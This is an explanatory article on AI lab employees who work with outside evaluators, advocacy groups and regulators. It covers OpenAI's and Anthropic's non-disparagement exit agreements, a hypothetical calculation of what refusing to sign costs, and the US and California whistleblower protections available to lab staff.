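# Former AI lab employees who work with outside critics: contracts, legal protection, personal risk and how labs respond

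## Former staff, outside groups and the ties between them

Some people who quit AI companies or are fired from them go on to work with organisations that test, criticise or campaign against their former employers. Others keep their jobs while writing papers with such organisations, advising them or giving them money. The companies are mainly frontier labs, the few that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Disputes over these ties are usually about what an employee promised on joining or leaving, what the law protects, and how far a company may go to guard its secrets.

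Outside groups want insiders on their side because insiders have leverage. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, urged lab staff in the autumn of 2026 to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He argued that this pressure works partly because companies fear that their own staff will decide the company is in the wrong, and that hiring will then get harder. There is some evidence for this. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, although a company spokesperson credited the change to what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology. The labs also have a serious case for confidentiality, because they hold unreleased models, security details and research that rivals and hostile governments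 would like to have, and a leak can do damage whatever the motive. OpenAI told Curi's outlet, Axios, that keeping its systems safe takes a "deep level of trust" in the people who work on them.

### Four kinds of outside body

Advocacy groups campaign, lobby or litigate to change what labs or lawmakers do. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described one such group, the Midas Project, as an AI watchdog group. These groups have no right to enter a lab, so they work from public documents and whatever people inside choose to tell them.

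An outside evaluator tests a lab's models or practices, often with access granted by the lab. METR, a research nonprofit, is the evaluator that comes up most often in these disputes. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve or refuse the release of their non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control over the public report. An evaluator therefore holds confidential information under agreements with the labs and depends on them for continued access.

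A support organisation gives insiders legal, technical or practical help without running its own campaign against a lab. One example is Psst, a nonprofit that offers technology workers an encrypted place to leave information and lawyers to advise them.

The Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that draws on technology workers who want AI regulation. Super PACs are American political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on media campaigns to influence elections but may not give money directly to candidates (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). In June 2026, the Guardrails Alliance had about $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for Leading the Future, an opposing super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (The Next Web, 2026).

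A lab that objects to an employee's "outside ties" could be objecting to several different things, depending on the group involved. An engineer who shows a test result to an evaluator may be doing what the lab invited the evaluator in for or may be going beyond the agreed access. The answer depends on what the agreement said and who could approve the disclosure. If the engineer sends the same result to an advocacy group, there is no agreement to consult, and the lab has good grounds to call it a leak. A conversation with a support organisation's lawyer is usually about the employee's own legal position, and a lab that punished it would be discouraging staff from learning what they may lawfully say. A donation to a political committee need not carry any company information, so a lab that objected to one would be objecting to the employee's politics.

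Both OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they don't interfere with their employees' political giving. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told employees in February 2026 that the company lets them "express their ideological beliefs in terms of who they support", as Gold (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. At least four OpenAI employees have since given to the Guardrails Alliance. Anthropic says that its employees donate as private citizens. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, in federal filings up to the end of March 2026, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. Brockman has also given to Leading the Future, and Anthropic as a company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation.

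### Five positions an insider can hold

A current employee with outside contacts has the most to lose, since the job, the salary and any unvested equity (shares not yet earned, which an employee forfeits on leaving) all depend on the company's goodwill. Such contacts are still common in AI research. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which made the case for reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, was written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but also at METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. Labs have also tolerated a fair amount of open criticism. Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the post after OpenAI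 had dismissed Korbak.

People who resign and speak out choose their timing and no longer have a job to protect. The best-known recent example is Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race between labs. Agreements they signed can still bind them, as can any shares that the company could make hard to keep or sell.

Dismissed employees have difficulty being believed because they have to answer the company's stated reason for dismissing them, and outsiders can rarely check either account. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They replied that this was a pretext.

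A former lab employee who works for an outside group has its backing when speaking publicly, but puts the group's reputation at stake as well as their own. The stakes are higher for those who found such a group, because funders and journalists tend to treat the founder and the group as one. In either role, the former employer may suspect a grudge, and other critics may wonder whether the person is influenced by friends still at the lab or by shares they still own.

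People can move through several of these positions quickly. Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic until the end of August 2026. Two weeks later he was publicly explaining his resignation and preparing to start at METR.

None of the five positions makes anyone a whistleblower in law, although in ordinary speech the word covers almost any insider who criticises an employer. Statutes usually protect the act of giving a recipient named in the statute information that the worker reasonably believes shows a breach of the law or a kind of danger the statute names. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and he supported this with incidents that METR and Anthropic had already published. He also wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified of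 the systems they were building, and the one he named had said much the same in public. The essay discloses so little that it probably contains no protected disclosure.

As a result, a critic like Benton can reach a large audience and have no statutory protection, while an engineer who quietly sends one document to the right regulator may be fully protected and never become known. Contractual limits depend on the type of clause. A confidentiality agreement covers specified company information and generally does not restrict the use of facts that are already public. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company even when the criticism reveals nothing secret, so it could apply to an essay based entirely on published sources.

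### Careers that cross between labs, evaluators, government and advocacy

Most people who leave a lab go to other labs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data firm Zeki published by Fortune (2026). The remaining 40% includes anyone who joined an evaluator or an advocacy group, as well as everyone who went to a start-up, a university or a smaller company.

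Benton and Josh Engels both left AI labs for METR, an evaluator, to investigate incidents in which AI systems depart from human instructions or intentions, International Business Times reported in *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Engels had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

Others have moved from outside groups to the labs. Korbak worked on honesty training at Anthropic, moved to the AI Security Institute, and then joined OpenAI, according to his biography at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. When the monitorability paper appeared in July 2025, Wang was also at the Institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research. By the autumn of 2026 all three had worked at OpenAI, while Benton, a co-author at Anthropic, had left for METR. The field is small, and opponents are often former collaborators. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,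 was publicly arguing with an outside critic over whether a new OpenAI model's reasoning could still be monitored. The Next Web (2026) noted that both men's names were on the monitorability paper.

People move between governments and AI labs in both directions. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining Britain's AISI, where he is chief scientist. He gave his reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. Dean Ball, a White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026. In its report on his move, fnnews (2026) said some policy experts worry that companies are hiring away the people who would otherwise regulate them.

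Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center (the nonprofit in which METR began as a team), and then went to work for the US government's AI testing centre. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described this as a seat on the company's board too, but the Foundation's announcement lists him only as a non-voting observer there. He is keeping his government post but, under the terms of the announcement, must recuse himself there from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also means that one of the government's more experienced evaluators can no longer work on evaluations.

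The path from lab to advocacy is less clear. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. That summer he told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked there on the safety of highly capable AI, about 16 remained. He now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its forecasts. Its work is closer to research than to lobbying, though the forecasts are plainly meant to change policy. He also sits on the board of directors of Apollo Research, so a lab that used Apollo as an evaluator would be dealing with an organisation that one of OpenAI's best-known critics helps to govern. Both parties would want this disclosed before they share any confidential material, though it does not make Apollo's tests unsound.

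### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

- December 2020: Dario Amodei and several colleagues leave OpenAI; they found Anthropic the next year.
- 2021: Christiano leaves OpenAI and founds the Alignment Research Center.
- April 2024: Kokotajlo quits OpenAI.
- May 2024: Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI, saying that safety has taken second place to products.
- June 2024: Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about AI.
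- April 2025: Twelve former OpenAI employees offer a court their view of the company's restructuring, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk.
- July 2025: Lab staff, evaluators and government researchers publish the monitorability paper together.
- Second half of 2025: OpenAI serves subpoenas on nonprofits that have criticised it.
- Early 2026: More than 450 people, most of them Google employees, sign a letter backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, Engadget reports.
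- June 2026: The Guardrails Alliance starts spending on congressional races.
- 28 July 2026: Lab employees publish the petition *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic, as told in AP's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026).
- 9 September 2026: Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation board becomes public.
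- 11 September 2026: Benton and Engels explain their moves to METR.
- October 2026: OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

### The July 2026 petition and how many employees it represents

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the best available measure of how widely lab employees share these concerns. Its signers want the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out. They do not ask any company to slow down now. The petition opened with 1,134 names, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 within a week, and Wang, who was still at OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386.

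The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text after it was published. An employee who signed took very little risk, at least at those two companies, so the petition doesn't show how many employees are dissidents or would sign something their employer opposed.

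Wang also guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. That looks too high, because 1,386 signers would be 8 to 10% only if the labs employed between about 14,000 and 17,000 people. Andrew Trask, whose tally appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), took headcounts from LinkedIn on the day the petition came out and found more than 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation alone. He matched 1,095 signatures to those three, or about 4%. Even if all 1,386 signers, including those who signed later, had worked at those three companies, which they did not, the share would be only a little over 5%.

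Trask's numbers are rough too. LinkedIn profiles go out of date, and some of the Google signers may work outside the units whose staff he counted. His denominators also appear to include whole companies, even sales and legal departments, so the share among researchers could be much higher than 4%. But the differences between labs are too large for such errors to explain. By his count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, so Wang's range fits Anthropic but not the other two.

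## What an exit agreement can forbid, and what refusing it costs

An employee who leaves a lab may face five sets of terms. Some date from the first day at work, and refusing to sign anything when leaving does not undo them. The company presents others in the last week, and the employee can refuse those. How much refusing costs depends mostly on whether the company has tied the signature to new money or to shares the employee has already earned.

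### The papers, from the first day to the last

New employees usually have to sign a **confidentiality agreement**. It covers information such as model designs, security arrangements and unreleased results, and it generally outlasts the job. For a trade secret, the duty lasts as long as the information stays secret. Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, but his earlier confidentiality promises still bound him. For many critics, confidentiality is the tighter restriction. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR explained in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the spring of 2024, that a confidentiality agreement already rules out criticism based on anything seen inside the company.

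The **equity documents** come with the first grant of shares and apply for as long as the employee holds the equity. They set the vesting schedule, under which the employee earns the shares in instalments, often with none until a minimum period has passed. They also govern who may sell the shares and what happens to them when the employee leaves. At a private company, employees can hold shares for years because there is no stock market to sell on, so they wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell to a chosen buyer. The METR employee recalled that OpenAI gave only occasional chances to sell, and did not allow staff to donate their equity or give it to a colleague in the meantime.

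Equity documents can also require an employee to sign an agreement later without showing its text in advance. OpenAI's required departing employees to sign a "general release". An employee could argue that this meant only giving up legal claims, so the company had no right to add a lifelong ban on criticism. The argument looks reasonable, but anyone relying on it had to be ready for a lawsuit with their savings at stake.

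A **severance offer** is new money, typically some weeks or months of pay. Companies usually offer it to people they dismiss or lay off, and less often to people who resign. An employee who refuses it gives up that money but loses nothing they already own. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covered the dispute over why OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, but neither side seems to have made any severance terms public.

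In exchange for severance, the company normally wants a **release of claims**, a promise not to sue over anything that happened before the signature, such as an unfair dismissal or an unpaid bonus. The release is permanent for those events and generally doesn't extend to later ones. It doesn't limit what the person may say. Someone who believes the stated reason for their dismissal was a pretext may still lose more by signing it than by signing any other exit document, because they give up the lawsuit in which the company would have to produce its evidence. Statutes restrict which claims and disclosure rights a person can sign away.

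The **non-disparagement clause** is usually part of the severance agreement or the release, and can last for a fixed period or for life. If it is mutual, the company also promises not to speak ill of the employee. It often comes with a non-solicitation clause, which stops the leaver from recruiting former colleagues or taking customers, and a secrecy clause, which forbids the leaver from revealing what the agreement contains. Secrecy is a particular problem for outside groups that hire former lab staff, because they cannot tell whether someone has no complaints or has promised not to voice them.

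### Why companies ask for these terms

Companies outside AI use the same clauses, mostly for innocent reasons. A dismissed employee often knows only part of the story, and the employer can't correct it in public without exposing colleagues who complained or giving the employee new grounds to sue. Even a hopeless claim is expensive to defend, so the company pays the employee not to bring one. It keeps the sum confidential so that the next person to leave doesn't demand the same. An employee who would rather be free to talk can decline the money.

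Labs can also argue that they can't always defend themselves fully. When a named researcher accuses a lab of recklessness, investors and legislators listen, but the test results that might answer the accusation may be too sensitive to publish.

These are fair reasons to pay a dismissed employee to stay quiet about a personal quarrel. They are much weaker for safety concerns, because labs ask the public to trust their own accounts of dangerous systems, and the clause silences the people best able to contradict those accounts. None of these reasons justifies OpenAI's practice of making people sign to keep pay they had already earned.

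### OpenAI's exit papers and the reversal of May 2024

According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had asked departing employees for a lifelong promise not to criticise it since at least 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit and had no equity to use as a threat. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision linking the promise to equity had been in place since 2019.

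OpenAI's equity documents required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested units, which were shares they had already earned. The release OpenAI then sent contained the non-disparagement promise, which banned derogatory statements to any third party made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It also required signers to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and it made anyone who broke these promises liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer, without limit.

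Departing employees had little time to get advice. In two cases Vox examined, the exit agreements expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

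OpenAI also used access to tender offers to pressure people to sign. After one former employee declined the first agreement and looked for a lawyer, the company stopped telling him it could cancel his equity and wrote instead that people who did not sign would be shut out of future tender offers. He would still own the units, but with no other way to sell them, he might never get any money for them.

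Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024, believing he was giving up his equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million. It made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox. The passage that Willison copied to his website says that the agreement banned criticism for life, that even admitting it existed was a breach, and that people who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing this should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it.

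Vox then published the documents. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. The papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and decide who could take part in share sales. Kwon had signed a separation letter that contained the 60-day condition.

What Altman knew remains in dispute. A signature shows that the papers reached him, but not that he read every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a declaration accompanying the ex-employees' brief in the Musk lawsuit that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov was working for Anthropic by then, so he had a competitor's interest as well as first-hand experience.

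OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. On 23 May it wrote to each former employee that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that the company would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The exception probably applied to few people, mainly those who had left to found Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

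Under those terms, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had expected to lose. Sayidali and colleagues say the company backed down because of media coverage, and they note that the law gave him little protection. His case is therefore a poor guide to what happens to people who refuse quietly.

The reversal also left some questions unresolved. In some of the emails, OpenAI said it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, while in others it released people only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. One person who had worked there in 2017 got the narrower version and concluded that the secrecy clause still prevented him from announcing his release, so he wrote to the company for permission before saying anything. The METR employee pointed out that the original agreement required both parties to sign any change, so the legal effect of an email was uncertain. OpenAI had also not yet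 promised to stop excluding people from share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

The number of people who had signed is unclear. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 might have, five of whom had publicly reported being released by the time the post appeared. But the 500 counts former staff, so it must include people who never saw the agreement or who refused it. The post originally named several people in AI policy and safety evaluation who might be under the agreement, and three of them replied that they had never signed. Their replies weaken the estimate and show how little an outsider could tell while the agreement was secret. The post invited anyone who was free of the agreement to say so publicly, which would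 make the silence of the others easier to interpret.

It is also unclear how much criticism the clause prevented. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the ban on "interfering" with the company's relationships was aimed at people who poached its business contacts, and did not cover everything that might harm the business. The METR employee, who had signed, later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. They could not recall ever holding back for fear of a financial penalty, and had assumed that the clause allowed factual criticism. Having signed probably mattered to them more because they wanted labs to see them as someone who keeps promises and can be trusted with confidential information. This is one person's memory, and they had already sold all their OpenAI equity. Someone with savings still in the company might have been far more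 cautious.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, and a letter dated 1 July 2024 urged its chair, Gary Gensler, to act on it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits anyone from impeding a person from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The letter cited SEC precedents to support its case, beginning with the agency's sanction of the engineering company KBR over a non-disclosure agreement.

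Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who has long campaigned on whistleblowing, obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how often since 2023 employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He set a deadline of 15 August.

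The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action against OpenAI over the agreements. The agency does not normally announce investigations that end without a charge, so it may have investigated and found too little to act on, accepted the changes OpenAI had already made as sufficient, or never pursued the complaint.

The SEC still enforces this rule. On 22 May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements for senior staff, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The agreements did not stop staff from helping an SEC investigation, but they made staff give up any whistleblower award they might earn by doing so, and the SEC treated that as a violation. A lab that put a similar waiver in its exit papers would be taking a real risk. But the rule protects only conversations with the SEC about securities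 law. It would not help a former employee who broke a non-disparagement promise by talking to a newspaper or to METR.

### Anthropic's 2024 statement and the terms at other labs

In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged its own non-disparagement clauses after a critic wrote online that the company had made departing staff sign them and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had never tied the clauses to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against a person raising safety concerns.

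McCandlish also wrote that some of the old agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause. A former employee replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to discuss even its existence. McCandlish then said Anthropic was not denying that it had used confidential non-disparagement agreements, and repeated that everyone could now speak about them. The company later released this employee from his agreement entirely. It was less clear whether Anthropic had dropped the clause completely for others who had signed, or only for criticism about safety.

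A person who refused Anthropic's terms risked much less than one who refused OpenAI's. They lost a severance payment, which may have been a few months' salary, but kept their shares. The secrecy was the same, though, and made a former employee's silence just as hard to interpret.

No frontier lab appears to have published its full standard exit agreement for 2025 or 2026, so outsiders rely on company statements and disputes. The promise of May 2024 is still the best evidence about OpenAI's agreement, and McCandlish's statement is the best evidence about Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, counted that statement in Anthropic's favour in its review of whistleblowing records.

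Meta is the one company in this group with a recent record of enforcing a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical book about the company. Meta secured an order that stops her from disparaging it, and the British MP Louise Haigh said in 2025 that each breach could cost her $50,000. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it. In its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable but judged that "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" undermined it. The institute also notes that the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, had found some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses unlawful. Wynn-Williams did not work on AI models, but her case shows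 AI researchers at Meta how their employer treats a signed non-disparagement clause.

The severance terms at Google DeepMind and xAI do not seem to be public. One person who had worked at both OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote in 2024 that he was under a "time-bounded" non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, which he considered far more normal than OpenAI's terms. His account covers only one contract, from before the period in question, and no similar account is available for xAI.

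### A hypothetical calculation: signing, negotiating or refusing

The following numbers are invented. A researcher resigns from a private lab with $2 million in vested equity and $1 million unvested. The lab has the powers that OpenAI's documents gave it in early 2024, so it can cancel vested shares and can exclude a former employee from tender offers. Each year of waiting for a sale reduces what the shares are worth to the researcher, because dividing by 1.1 for every year allows for the risk of holding something that nobody can buy. The value today of the vested equity is then:

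$2 million × (1 − chance of cancellation) ÷ 1.1^(years until sale)

If the researcher signs, the lab will not cancel the shares, and the researcher can sell them at the next tender offer, a year away. If the researcher negotiates, they pay a lawyer $20,000 to get the non-disparagement clause removed and cannot sell until the second year. There is also a 5% chance that the deadline passes and the lab cancels the shares. If the researcher refuses to sign, the chance of cancellation is 20%, and they cannot sell for four years.

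| | Sign | Negotiate | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancellation | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Years until sale | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Value today of vested equity, after legal fees | $1,818,000 | $1,550,000 | $1,093,000 |
| Cost compared with signing | none | $268,000 | $725,000 |
| Unvested equity lost by leaving | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The unvested $1 million is gone in every column. It matters to the decision to resign, but has no bearing on whether to sign.

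Refusing costs $725,000. If the lab promised never to cancel anyone's shares but could still bar the researcher from selling for four years, the delay alone would cost about $452,000, more than 60% of that total. OpenAI's assurance in May 2024 that it would not cancel vested units therefore solved only part of the problem.

The chance of cancellation is the hardest to estimate. If it is 50%, the cost of refusing rises to more than $1.1 million. Altman said that OpenAI had never carried out the threat, which suggests the chance in 2024 may have been low, but a person with seven days to decide and a letter warning about their equity had no way of knowing that.

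An average also understates the risk to someone whose wealth is nearly all in one company. In the example, one in five researchers who refuse to sign end up with nothing, and for a family in Kokotajlo's position that would have meant losing most of what it owned. The table also leaves out some drawbacks of signing, including unlimited liability for a later breach and the loss of the freedom to speak. A researcher who cares only about expected value should refuse if that freedom is worth more than $725,000 to them. Negotiation looks attractive only because the example assumes that the lab usually agrees. If the lab doesn't agree, the researcher has paid the lawyer and still has to choose between signing and refusing.

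The amount a person loses by refusing to sign depends heavily on the arrangement. If only severance depends on signing, as at Anthropic before June 2024, someone earning $400,000 a year who turns down three months' pay loses $100,000 but keeps all their vested shares. Shares in a listed company are much harder to use as leverage, because the holder can sell them on the open market. According to Fortune (2026), Google and Meta have given AI researchers stock on accelerated schedules that let them turn it into cash, sometimes within months.

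Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six before any equity vests. He therefore had no vested Anthropic shares to lose by refusing an exit agreement. His cost was equivalent to the bottom row of the table, but it resulted from when he resigned. He would have lost the equity even if he had signed everything and said nothing publicly. Two more months would have secured the first instalment, whose value he does not appear to have disclosed. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had already earned his equity and put it at risk by refusing to sign.

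Coxon gave the lost equity as evidence of his sincerity, since he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is fair as far as Anthropic is concerned, but Axios also reported that he still holds equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. This gives him a financial interest in one of Anthropic's main competitors, although warning that the whole industry is dangerous seems unlikely to help that interest. The equity also gives OpenAI more financial leverage over him than Anthropic has, if OpenAI's current documents still let the company choose who may sell.

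## Which disclosures the law protects

Some disclosures are lawful whatever the employee has signed. Whether a disclosure is lawful depends on who makes it, what it contains and who receives it. In American law, the outcome depends more often on the recipient than on the content, although AI researchers tend to worry most about the content. A researcher who could safely give a document to a regulator may have no protection for giving the same document to METR or the Midas Project.

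Laws also differ in what they protect the employee from. An immunity stops the company from winning a lawsuit over the disclosure. A ban on retaliation gives the employee a legal claim if the company dismisses or punishes them for it. Some laws cancel contract terms that forbid the disclosure. Few laws do all three, so an employee can be safe from a lawsuit and still lose their job.

### Federal law on trade secrets, securities and labour

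Anyone who takes technical information out of a lab risks a trade-secret claim. In 2016 Congress created an exception, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to an attorney or a federal, state or local official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The exception also covers court filings made under seal. It applies to any individual, so former employees and contractors have the same immunity as current staff.

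The trade-secret immunity does not cover a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but does not suspect the lab of breaking any law. It blocks only trade-secret claims, so it does not stop a lab from dismissing an employee who qualifies for it, and it does not protect someone who broke into a system to get the documents. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee who signed the agreement in a federal trade-secret case.

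Evaluators, advocacy groups and reporters are not permitted recipients, though the wording leaves some room for argument. An employee may disclose to an official "directly or indirectly", which might cover a group that only carried a document to a regulator. The attorney doesn't have to be the employee's own, so a lawyer advising through a support organisation such as Psst should qualify. A lawyer on the staff of an advocacy group might also qualify, but this is untested, and it would apply only if the employee's sole purpose was to report a suspected violation and the lawyer kept the secret from the group's campaigners.

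The SEC's Rule 21F-17, the basis of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit papers, bars threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who wants to talk to SEC staff. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and in 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over its separation agreements. The rule could cover a hidden safety incident if the lab had told investors that its controls were working.

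Two other securities laws protect employees against retaliation. The Dodd-Frank Act covers only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers people who report fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor, but it applies mainly to listed companies. Google and Meta staff therefore have a protection that staff at private labs generally lack.

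Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act is unusual because it doesn't specify who may receive a disclosure. It protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this can include appeals to people outside the workplace. Two researchers who told an advocacy group about oppressive exit terms, or about discipline for talking to outsiders, would have a good argument that Section 7 protected them.

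Employees would have a much weaker claim to protection under US labour law if they told outside critics that a model was dangerous to the public, because the activity has to concern their own interests at work. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about the heat on their unit, because it judged that they were acting for the patients. Attacks on a company's product are also risky. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, had handed out leaflets that criticised the quality of their station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute.

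Supervisors and independent contractors have no rights under Section 7. A supervisor is anyone, whatever their job title, who uses independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or who effectively recommends such decisions. Benton, who led a research team at Anthropic, may well have met this definition, while a more senior scientist who directs nobody may not. An employee with a claim must file a charge with the Board within six months and cannot go straight to court.

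### California's general law and SB 53

Most American frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the main whistleblower law is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees who disclose information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. They may disclose it to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They may also testify before a public body holding an inquiry. The section bars company rules that would prevent such disclosures or testimony.

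Section 1102.5 does not cover reports of a danger that is legal, however serious it is. The section also has an exception for employers who act against staff for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. If an employee reports an offence to a regulator and attaches details of an unreleased model, the employer may argue that the exception covers the attachment. The federal immunity would help against a trade-secret suit but would not stop the employer from firing the employee. It is safer to send the regulator only what it needs to understand the suspected offence.

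In September 2025, California enacted a law written for AI labs, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It sets rules on safety plans and incident reports and adds a chapter of worker protections to the Labor Code. Those protections took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. They apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

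SB 53 protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but an engineer who comes across the test results while fixing a server probably does not, and neither does a contractor.

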